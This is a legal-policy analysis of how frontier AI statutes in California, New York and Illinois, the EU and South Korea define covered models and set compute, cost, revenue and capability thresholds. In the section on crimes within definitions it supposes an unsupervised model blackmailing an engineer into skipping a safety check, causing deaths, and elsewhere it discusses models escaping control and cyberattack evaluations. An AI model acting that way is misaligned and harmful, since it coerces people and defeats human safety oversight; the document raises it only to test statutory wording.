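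New York's requirements could diverge from California's even if the bill fails. The March rewrite gave New York's AI office broad power to make rules and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power, so the two statutes already differ in who can add to them, despite their nearly identical wording. A legislature that copies New York's version should decide whether to give its own agency that power, because that will determine how long the rest of the copied text stays the same. If it does, it could require the agency to publish a comparison with other states' rules before each change, so that any divergence is at least deliberate.

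SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The legislature would have to enact any change. If it did, the definitions in the New York and Illinois statutes would not automatically change, and the three laws would differ in the most settled part of their common text.

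## Writing definitions and cross-references that survive copying

The California, New York and Illinois acts contain whole paragraphs that match, but some of these have different effects because they depend on a word that only one state defines, on a state's criminal code, or on an incorrect section number. A drafter can find most of these problems by comparing the texts line by line, and can fix them easily before a bill passes.

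### What matches and what changed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines 12 terms in its main chapter. New York's act has all 12 and adds four, and Illinois's has a counterpart for each. The definitions of "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "foundation model" match in all three acts apart from punctuation and a few conjunctions. The exclusions from catastrophic risk match as closely: information that people could find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. The acts differ in some of their other definitions.

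| Term | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Full definition of an "artificial intelligence model" | Same as California | Takes its meaning from another Illinois act |
| Person | No definition | Individuals and nongovernmental organisations | New York's list, with an extra comma |
| Deploy | Leaves out access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Same as California | Also leaves out access given mainly to research the model |
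| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power | Same as California | Trains or begins to train one; no mention of intention |
| Critical safety incident | Two versions, in different codes | California's narrower version | California's narrower version |
| Covered employee | Defined in the Labor Code | No definition | California's wording |

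Each act defines a foundation model as an artificial intelligence model with certain features, so the copied definition depends on what "artificial intelligence" means. The California and New York acts define that term themselves. The Illinois act instead uses the definition in the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, a law about digital copies of people. Every frontier model would meet any plausible definition of AI, so this causes no trouble today. But if legislators later rewrite the definition in the likeness law to deal with cloned voices, they may change the frontier law without noticing. Another state that copies the Illinois act will also copy a reference to a statute it doesn't have.

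New York's definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a government body that trains a frontier model has no duties. Illinois uses the same list, but a stray comma turns "business trust" into "business, trust". The comma makes no practical difference, because the closing words cover every private organisation. California's main chapter doesn't define the term, which leaves its courts to decide whether a government body counts.

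This is most likely to matter for universities. Illinois has no academic exemption like New York's, so a private university in Illinois that released a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report, while the state university probably would not. A company owned by a foreign government could also argue that the list doesn't cover it, because the word "other" implies that every entity on the list is nongovernmental. A court might well reject this argument, but a few words on state-owned companies would have settled the question.

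The extra word in Illinois's definition of "deploy" affects outside research. A developer that lets a university laboratory study a model's inner workings has not deployed the model in Illinois, but it has in California and New York unless the study counts as "evaluating" the model. Because deployment triggers the transparency report, the same study could require a report in California and New York but not in Illinois.

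Illinois also shortened the definition of a frontier developer. In California and New York, a company that intends to use enough computing power is a frontier developer from the start of training. The Illinois text omits intention and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount. A company halfway through a training run could argue that it has no frontier model yet and so no duty to report an accident. The argument is weak because the act also covers anyone who "initiates the training" of such a model, but the California and New York wording rules it out.

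Copying also garbled the computing threshold. The New York State Senate's print of the bill has it as "10º26", and the Illinois legislature's web page has "1026", presumably because software dropped the superscript. No court would read the Illinois threshold as 1,026 operations, but legislatures could avoid the error by also writing the number in words, as "one hundred septillion", just as they routinely do with sums of money.

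Finally, all three acts leave some important terms undefined, including "cyberattack". They also use three undefined phrases for injury: "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk, "bodily injury" in the definition of an incident, and "serious physical injury" in the rule on emergencies. Judges may interpret these phrases using their own jurisdictions' criminal codes, which differ.

### Crimes as part of a definition

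One branch of the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that acts with no meaningful human oversight. The model must either carry out a cyberattack or do something that, if a human had done it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft". None of the statutes identifies whose criminal law applies. Judges would most likely use their own state's, so the same words would cover different conduct from state to state.

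Assault is the best example. California defines it as "an unlawful attempt, coupled with a present ability, to commit a violent injury" (Justia, *CA Penal Code § 240*, 2024), so nobody has to get hurt. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Williams* that the attacker must actually know the facts that make physical force a probable and direct result of the act, so someone who should have known them but didn't is not guilty.

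The New York State Senate's *Assault in the third degree* (2014) defines the basic offence as causing physical injury intentionally or recklessly, or with criminal negligence if a weapon is involved. The Illinois General Assembly's *Assault* instead covers anyone who knowingly puts another person in reasonable apprehension of a battery. Battery, which means actually hitting or hurting someone, is a separate crime in Illinois, and the frontier law doesn't list it.

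| What an unsupervised model does | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers trucks at a crowd, which scatters in time | Assault | No assault, because there is no injury | Assault |
| Knowingly drops a load on 60 workers who don't see it coming | Assault | Assault | Battery, but no assault |
| Runs machinery recklessly and injures 60 workers | Probably no assault | Assault | Probably no assault |

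The requirement of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage makes most of this variation harmless. The truck case never counts, however a state defines assault. If a model deliberately kills dozens of people, that is murder in every state, so the definition of assault doesn't matter. Many of the remaining cases fall under another part of the definition, because a model that injures people on a large scale will often have hacked something or escaped its user's control.

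That leaves only the narrow set of cases in which a model stays within its permissions, hacks nothing, and seriously injures more than 50 people without committing murder. The dropped load and the reckless machinery are both such cases, and the three states could classify them differently. Reckless killing is also uncertain, because it may amount only to manslaughter, which isn't on the list. A legislature can tolerate these gaps if it keeps the 50-person test. If it copies the list of crimes but lowers the number, perhaps towards the single death that counts as a serious incident in the EU, many more cases would depend on the local meaning of assault.

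For theft, California and New York differ mostly in the names they use. California merged larceny, embezzlement and obtaining property by false pretenses into one crime of theft in 1927, according to an opinion in the case archive cite.case.law. New York calls the same conduct larceny. Justia's *Larceny; Defined* (2022) shows that the New York offence includes false pretenses and is listed under "Offenses Involving Theft", so a New York judge should be able to match the terms easily. A theft worth over $1 billion would probably also involve a cyberattack.

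Extortion is less straightforward. The New York State Senate's *Larceny; pleading and proof* treats property "obtained by extortion" as a kind of larceny, so the crime involves taking property. Illinois has no statute called extortion, according to the defence firm Combs Waterkotte. The nearest offence is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Intimidation*, which covers threats meant to make a person do, or not do, any act. Suppose a model blackmails an engineer into skipping a safety check, causing an explosion that kills 60 people. If an Illinois judge treats intimidation as extortion, the model's conduct is on the list. In New York it may not be, because the model took no property.

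The acts also share a problem unrelated to local differences. Each of these crimes has a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, but the definition treats only the *conduct* as if a human had committed it and doesn't specify what that human knows or wants. A court would have to decide whether to look for something like intent in the model, ask what a person acting that way would normally have intended, or ignore the mental element. Because the three acts use identical words, three sets of courts must now answer the same question, and they may not agree.

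### Two definitions of one incident

California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice because it puts developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code and whistleblower rules in the Labor Code. In AGORA's copy of the whole act, the Labor Code section defines "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by reference to the Business and Professions Code chapter. It restates the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" in full, and the restated definitions differ from the originals.

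In the main chapter, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Labor Code version also counts theft that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". It uses "foundation model" throughout instead of "frontier model", so the computing threshold doesn't apply.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to drain $200 million from bank accounts without injuring anyone. This is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not under the main chapter, so the developer doesn't have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The main chapter also counts a catastrophic risk that has come to pass as a critical safety incident, but that requires a loss of more than $1 billion.

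The wider definition helps to determine which employees count as *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but not what they may report. They may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the main chapter. A covered employee who disclosed the $200 million theft would need to show one of those, or rely on California's general whistleblower law.

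Illinois put both sets of rules in one act and used the narrower set of definitions for both. The whistleblower sections of the two laws read almost alike, but because of the definitions, Illinois's special protection probably covers fewer people. An employee who works only on the safety of models below the computing threshold has this protection in California but not in Illinois, though the general whistleblower laws of both states still apply.

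SB 53 doesn't explain why the definitions differ. Lawmakers may have wanted the employee protections to reach further than the incident-reporting duty, which would be a sensible policy, or they may have amended one copy and not the other. A legislature that adopts both parts should decide whether it wants to protect the wider group of employees. If it does, it should put the extra words in the definition of "covered employee", where readers will see them.

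### References that broke in the move

California's section 22757.12 requires summaries of internal-use risk assessments to be sent to the state. Section 22757.13 exempts the summaries from the public records law, describing them as assessments "pursuant to Section 22757.12". New York's corresponding sections are 1421 and 1422, but it moved the duty to send summaries into section 1422(2). The exemption, in section 1422(6), still refers to section 1421. The official text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), revised on 3 April, contains this mismatch. New York updated other references correctly, including the one in its penalty section, so this looks like an oversight.

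It could matter because New York's Freedom of Information Law makes all agency records public unless an exemption applies, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A journalist could request a developer's summaries and argue that no exemption covers them, since section 1421 doesn't require anyone to submit such a document.

The state would have good replies. Section 1421 makes developers describe how they assess the risks of internal use, so the assessments arguably happen "pursuant to" that section, even though the summaries go to the state under another. Section 1422(2) also requires the office to set up a way to submit the summaries "confidentially". A court would probably keep them secret. But until one does, a cautious company has a reason to write vaguer summaries, which defeats the purpose of requiring them. The act also exempts any report that the office passes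 to another government body, whichever section the report was made under, so the attorney general's copy of a summary might have firmer protection than the original.

The error in the Illinois act is harder to correct through interpretation. Section 15(f) lists the records that are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act, and its fifth item is "any covered employee report made under Section 30". But the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 only makes the act's duties additional to those in other laws. The official PDF from the Illinois General Assembly has the same error as the web version. The amendment to the Freedom of Information Act can't fix it, because the amendment only refers back to section 15(f).

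Read literally, the exemption protects nothing, because employees cannot file reports under section 30. Courts can correct an obvious drafting error when the intended meaning is clear, as it is here, since only section 20 deals with employee reports. Illinois's general records law also exempts the identity of people who complain to agencies, but that exemption might not cover the contents of a report, and at a company with a small safety team the contents could easily reveal who wrote it. Employees have to decide whether to come forward before any court has ruled, so the uncertainty could deter some reports even if the state eventually wins.

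Copying also spreads undefined terms. New York's section 1428(5) sets a daily penalty for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without filing an ownership disclosure. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", and Illinois copied the phrase into its section 18(e). Both disclosure sections also refer to an "owner" that neither act has introduced, perhaps a leftover from an older registration law. A judge would probably read the phrases sensibly, but a company facing a penalty could still challenge them.

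Official summaries are no safer to copy from. The legislative counsel's digest printed at the head of SB 53 describes the confidential documents as assessments of risk from "internet use", but the wording in the act is "internal use".

### Shared sources abroad

The US definitions are related to definitions used in other countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in 2023. Under the revised version, an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments, and systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The EU AI Act's definition follows this closely.

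California and New York use the same core, but they drop the examples of outputs and the reference to adaptation, and they apply the wording to an AI *model*. In OECD usage, a model is one component of a system, alongside others such as the software that feeds it data. A developer could therefore dispute whether the safety filters around a model are part of the "model" under state law. Otherwise the OECD text works well as a shared source, mainly because every frontier model meets the definition and other definitions decide which companies have duties.

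The definition of "foundation model" also seems to have European origins. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed to define one as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". California's definition has the same three elements and even uses the same unusual word, "distinctive". The final AI Act replaced the term with "general-purpose AI model", which depends on the generality that a model displays, while the state definitions depend partly on what the developer designed the model for. A model intended for one field that turned out to be broadly capable would therefore fit the European definition more easily than the state ones.

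*Systemic risk*, the EU's central term, has much less in common with catastrophic risk. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the models. The definition sets no casualty threshold, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident.

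A model that gradually manipulated large numbers of voters over several months could pose a systemic risk under the European rules, but not a catastrophic risk under the state laws, because it would involve no deaths, property damage or single incident. The European Code of Practice names four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The state definition has close counterparts to all of these except manipulation. An assessment written for Europe should therefore cover most of what the state laws require, but one written for California would leave out part of what Europe requires.

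A third country that borrowed the European definition would also have to replace the parts specific to the EU. "Union market" means nothing elsewhere, and "fundamental rights" in the act refers to the EU's own charter. Such a country would do better to start with the dangers that both definitions cover (weapons, cyberattack and loss of control) and put the amount of harm in a separate provision. It could then choose its own casualty figure without rewriting the description of the dangers.

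### Drafting rules

Definitions should be self-contained. The Illinois definition of AI would be safer if the legislature had written it out. A term that appears in two codes should be defined in full in one and cross-referenced in the other. California did this for "foundation model" and had no discrepancy there. Terms like "whistleblower" and "trade secret" are exceptions, because a state already has a body of law on them that the new act should fit.

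Drafters should describe conduct instead of naming crimes. For a fourth US state this conflicts with the advice to copy definitions exactly, but an added sentence can resolve the conflict. It leaves the shared text alone and fixes the meaning of the four words:

> In the definition of "catastrophic risk", "murder" means killing a person; "assault" means using force or a harmful substance against a person, or attempting to; "extortion" means using a threat to make a person give up property, or do or refrain from any act; and "theft" means taking property without the owner's consent or obtaining it by deception. A model's conduct meets one of these descriptions if a person with the same information would have expected it to have that result, whether or not that person would be guilty of a crime in this State.

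The last sentence replaces the mental element with an objective test. This test is broader than the criminal law of any of the three states because it would include some reckless killings that are now manslaughter, so a legislature should adopt it only if it wants that result. States that already have the law could add the same sentence, or their agencies could publish it as guidance. A country drafting a new law can leave out the references to crimes and use the descriptions directly.

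A confidentiality exemption is safer if it refers to a defined term rather than a section number. An act could define "protected record" as an incident report, a summary of an internal-use assessment or a report by a covered employee, and then exempt protected records from disclosure. Moving a duty to another section would not affect the exemption. Where a section number is unavoidable, a short description beside it, such as "section 20 (whistleblower protections)", would show a court what the drafters meant if the number was wrong.

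Drafters should also collect local terms in one place. California's main chapter names the Office of Emergency Services nearly 20 times, and a legislature that copies it has to change each one. Illinois defines "Agency" once. The same method would work for the other terms that an adopter must replace:

| Local term | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records law | California Public Records Act | Article 6 of the Public Officers Law | Freedom of Information Act |
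| General whistleblower law | Labor Code section 1102.5 | None in the act | Whistleblower Act |
| Employee hotline | Hotline under Labor Code section 1102.7 | None | Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline |
| Exempt research bodies | None | Accredited colleges in the state; Empire AI consortium | None |
| Fund that receives penalties | None in the act | None in the act | A named fund under the attorney general |

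Local terms that still make sense after copying need the most care, because drafters can easily miss them. All three acts exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. In a Canadian statute, that phrase would exempt the Canadian government instead of the American one, even though American agencies may be using the same models. A British drafter would notice the problem, because the UK has no federal government. The list of local terms should therefore include every reference to a government, a currency or a nation's security, even where the sentence still makes sense in the new jurisdiction.

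## Setting thresholds for models and companies

Even a definition that transfers well has to specify where coverage starts, and the frontier AI laws do this with numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, describes a *threshold* as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. A number is the easiest part of a statute to copy, but whether it covers the same companies elsewhere depends on what officials count towards it and who can change it later.

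### What a threshold must do to travel

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated that determination is, and whether anyone but the developer can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended much the same tests, which they called determination time, measurability and external verifiability. The department must also consult stakeholders and align with any federal definition that fits the act's purposes (Section 22757.14(b), as reproduced by AGORA).

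Developers need to know early whether a threshold covers them because they cannot meet some duties retrospectively. For example, a company that learns only after release that it should have followed certain rules for its training data cannot go back and follow them. Simplicity matters more for a threshold shared across jurisdictions than for one state's, since different agencies may make each judgement in the calculation differently.

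The best evidence for outside checks comes from New York City, where a law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but in practice lets employers decide whether their software is covered. In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't apply to them. Frontier developers also decide for themselves whether they are covered, though a $100 million training run is harder to hide than a program that sorts job applications.

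### Compute, cost, revenue, capability and designation

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers estimate it in advance to budget for a run, accepted methods for measuring it exist, and data-centre operators could in principle confirm it. It also needs no conversion between jurisdictions, because an arithmetic operation is the same everywhere. No other measure meets SB 53's criteria as well.

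Compute thresholds are weakly linked to risk because they take no account of how many people use a model, or for what. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours them but accepts that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, which makes any fixed threshold obsolete. Compute can be verified in principle, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that developers report, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as a cheap first filter and that legislators should not use it alone.

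*Training cost* thresholds are meant to spare small firms. New York's original act covered only models that met both the 10^26 operations threshold and a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, as MultiState explains. A 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have covered more models by requiring only one of the two. Another Illinois bill used cost alone, calculated at the prevailing market price of cloud computing. Without that rule, a company that owns its chips and one that rents them would get different totals for an identical run.

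A cost threshold also corresponds to a different amount of computation whenever prices change, even if the law stays the same. Suppose a chip sustains 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys about 7×10^25 operations, or twice as many if the price halves. Michigan's pending bill still relies on cost.

The three states use *revenue*, a company-level measure, to identify the frontier developers that can afford the heavier duties. The figure comes from company accounts, which are public if the company is listed on a stock exchange. But revenue is a poor indicator of danger. Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic company-level tests, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models while a large company from another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering those large companies by applying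 its revenue test only to developers that have already met the compute test. It still misses small firms with influential models, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day require further legislation.

The revenue test can also change a company's status overnight because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer whose revenue rises from $480 million in 2027 to $600 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, perhaps before it has finalized its 2028 accounts. Illinois allows 90 days before the audit duty begins, but none of the three acts allows any time to write the framework. Nor do they adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation. A country that copies the test will have to set a threshold in its own currency that suits its market.

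*Capability* thresholds come closest to what legislators worry about, such as whether a model can break into computer networks. However, developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and experts disagree about which tests to trust.

*Designation* leaves the decision to an authority. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though its provider can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, using criteria in an annex to the act that include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, and its reach. At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU are enough to establish reach. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models it should consider. Designation can cover a dangerous model that was trained with too little compute to cross the threshold.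 But it is the hardest approach to copy, because companies cannot predict the outcome and the adopting government needs an agency that can evaluate models.

### The figures

| Regime | Model threshold | Company threshold | Other route to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | None |
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations, and able to generate language, images or video | None | None |
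| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | None | Designation below the threshold |
| South Korea, safety duties | 10^26 operations, plus advanced technology and a serious risk to life, safety or rights | None | None |
| New York as signed in 2025, now repealed | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs | More than $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models | Distillation from a frontier model, at a cost above $5 million |

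South Korea's figure comes from the decree implementing its AI Basic Act. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, New York's distillation test covered only smaller models with abilities similar to the frontier model's.

The EU's lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the act itself. The guidelines were published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) sets out the two-part test in the table. The Commission's consultation paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European AI Office will base its enforcement of the act on them, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations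 for general-purpose AI models* notes. A country that copies the EU statute without the guidelines would therefore have no lower figure.

### What counts towards the number

The three state laws count training compute the same way. A developer adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning has grown in importance relative to *pretraining*, the initial run on a large body of data, so counting later training matters more each year.

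The EU counts more broadly. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble includes all computing intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning clearly fits that description. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for training. A developer that uses 9.5×10^25 operations for training and another 10^25 to generate the data could argue that it is below the American threshold. An agency could reply that the states' rule only lists what the total "shall include", and that the list is not complete. A new statute could settle this in one sentence by stating whether computing used to generate synthetic data counts.

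No regime counts the computing a model uses to answer questions, yet a model does better when a developer gives it more computing per question. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists adding computing in this way as one of four ways to get frontier abilities from a model that stays below a training threshold. The other three, which all need some extra training, are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model.

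Rules differ most on developers who modify existing models. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original's training compute is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. A firm that adapts a model trained with 3×10^25 operations would take on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than 10^25 operations.

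The state laws have no such fraction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that firms which only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers. The status of firms that fine-tune someone else's model is less clear. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than the threshold amount of computing power, which a small firm fine-tuning a released frontier model has not done. The Illinois definition leaves out the words about the person's own use and covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications include the original training run, so an official could read the definition to cover the small firm, though a court would probably resist that reading.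 The three definitions therefore differ materially on this point, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats them as materially identical.

### Three models and a shared one

Suppose three companies offer their models in all of these places, with all the laws in force.

| Model | California, New York and Illinois | European Union | South Korea |
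|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6×10^25 operations of pretraining and 5×10^25 of reinforcement learning; revenue $480 million | Duties of an ordinary frontier developer | Full systemic-risk duties | Over the compute figure; covered if it meets the other conditions |
| B: 3×10^25 operations; revenue $2 billion | None | Full systemic-risk duties | None |
| C: distilled, 10^24 operations | None | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates it | None |

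Model A passes the American threshold only because reinforcement learning counts. Its total is 1.1×10^26 operations, and pretraining alone would leave it far below the threshold. The company must publish the seven-item transparency report, report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Under the revenue test, the company is exempt from the framework, the summaries of risk assessments, the ownership disclosure and fees in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois audit. The states' civil penalties also apply only to large developers. If the company has an affiliate with sales of $30 million, it becomes a large developer, and all of these requirements and penalties apply.

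The company behind model B is four times as rich as the company behind model A, but it has no duties in any of the three states because the revenue test applies only to developers of frontier models. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models, but New York's act does not. In the EU, the company behind model B has the same duties as the company behind model A, so it would have to write a safety framework. It could publish that framework in America but could not be penalized there for ignoring it.

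Model C would also have fallen outside New York's original distillation test. At the prices assumed above, 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million, well below the test's $5 million threshold. In the EU it is a general-purpose model, so its provider needs technical documentation and a copyright policy. Releasing it under an open-source licence would remove some of those duties, though this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The computing used to generate the teacher model's outputs counts towards the European total, but the teacher's own training doesn't obviously count. If model C turned out to be as dangerous as its teacher, it would come under the systemic-risk rules only if it were designated.

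The counting rules can also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer when two companies train it in turn. Suppose one firm trains a model with 7×10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and a second firm applies 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The result is a frontier model because it took 1.2×10^26 operations in total, but neither firm used more than 10^26 itself, so in California and New York the model has no frontier developer. In Illinois the second firm might be one, on the broad reading. The EU treats both firms as providers, since the second used more than a third as many operations as the first. A legislature could close the gap by making the last developer responsible when the combined total passes the threshold and its own share exceeds a set fraction.

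### How many models pass each line

The estimate that only two companies had models above 10^26 dates from May 2026, and the number has probably risen since. The EU's 10^25 threshold covers many more models, and Epoch AI had counted over 30 by the middle of 2025. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 covers quite small models. The worked examples in the Commission's guidelines range from 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Leading models are hundreds of times larger.

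These counts will grow quickly. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

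A fixed compute threshold therefore brings in models that are no longer near the frontier and misses new models that reach dangerous abilities with less training. Raising the threshold fixes only the first problem. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer could not apply it without knowing how much computing its competitors had used, which they rarely disclose, so it would fail the early-notice test.

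### A common floor for capabilities

Large developers already set their own capability thresholds in their frameworks, as the state laws expect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) cites a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of what 12 companies' safety policies contain. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, eight have conditions for halting development, and all 12 have some mechanism for accountability. But the companies word their thresholds differently and often use private tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed one.

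Anterola and colleagues propose common floors that any company could exceed, each with a shared method of measurement. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start by estimating the expected harm from each type of attack, multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes. They do this with and without AI, then add up the differences across all types of attack to get the harm that AI adds. They then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. Limiting access to vetted customers poses less risk than open online access, and releasing weights that anyone can download may pose more.

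Under the simpler cyber floor, a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). No model did this before 2026, but two models released in April of that year have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten in its more recent evaluation, up from three in an earlier one. GPT-5.5 crossed the cyber threshold in OpenAI's policy, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A common floor would have required both companies to add safeguards.

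The trigger proposed by Anterola and colleagues requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt cannot decide the outcome. But with the interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement, so it adds nothing. A regulator would do better to require a lower end above, say, 5%. Mythos Preview would easily meet that threshold, but more trials would be needed to show whether GPT-5.5 does.

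They offer no floor for biological weapons. No single test covers the whole process of making and using a weapon, leaves room for models to improve, and is trusted by several companies. There are also no modern attacks of this kind to check an estimate against.

A model crosses the floor for AI that speeds up AI research if progress runs at five times the trend for at least three months. This reconciles two companies' policies. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to twice the normal rate, measured over a year. Twice the normal rate for a year adds one extra year of progress, and five times the normal rate for three months adds the same amount, four extra quarters. Anterola and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on an index that combines many benchmarks. It scored 16 points higher than a model that Anthropic released 134 days earlier, a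 gain of about 44 points a year against a baseline of 16. That is 2.7 times the trend, so it did not cross the floor. However, the method measures progress up to a model's release, and a model can only speed up research that comes after it.

Legislatures cannot use floors like these to determine which companies a law covers, because nobody knows a model's test results until the model exists, but they could use them to determine when a covered developer must add safeguards. SB 53 penalizes a developer for departing from its own framework, so the shared floor would have no legal force unless the framework included it. A legislature could require frameworks to adopt the cyber floor now and wait for better tests before requiring the others. If a state did this alone, its law would be somewhat less portable, because it would regulate the content of a document that California mostly leaves to the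 company.

### Changing the number

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that any legal definition of frontier AI be open to change, and Bommasani and colleagues say legislators should be able to replace the threshold's metric as well as its value. Amendment by statute allows both changes and keeps the decision with elected members, but it is slow, and uncoordinated across several states. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. New York and Illinois ask their agencies only for "recommended updates", without California's criteria, so the three states could receive different advice about the same threshold.

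Updating a threshold by agency rule is faster than amending a statute. The European Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. South Korea's government can amend its decree without a new statute. No American agency has this power over the threshold. New York's AI office can make rules to implement the act, but the act itself sets the threshold at 10^26, and a rule cannot contradict it.

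A statute could also follow another body's figure automatically. A fourth state might define a frontier model by the number in California's code "as amended from time to time", so that the two thresholds would always match. But California's legislators would then decide whom the other state regulates, and that state's voters cannot remove them. Lawyers call this a *delegation* problem, because state constitutions give lawmaking power to the legislature and courts limit how far it can hand that power to others. Copying California's current number avoids this problem because the legislators know what number they are voting for.

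Courts differ on how strictly to treat laws that adopt standards set elsewhere. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a proposed city measure tying firefighters' pay to the average in Los Angeles was not an unlawful delegation, because the city would have settled the policy itself and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay. New York's constitution restricts laws that incorporate other laws by reference, but a special clause lets the state's income tax follow federal definitions as they change. Under the reasoning in *Kugler*, a reference to a federal frontier AI law would be easier to defend than one to a private standard, because Congress would be regulating the same companies for a similar purpose. A reference to an EU threshold would probably meet political objections before any legal ones.

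A drafter can get most of the benefit without the risk by having the state's own agency make each change:

> "Frontier model" means a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or another number that the Agency adopts by rule under this section. If the United States or another State with a substantially similar law changes its number, the Agency shall, within 120 days, either propose the same number or publish its reasons for not doing so. A change does not end duties that already apply to a model still in use.

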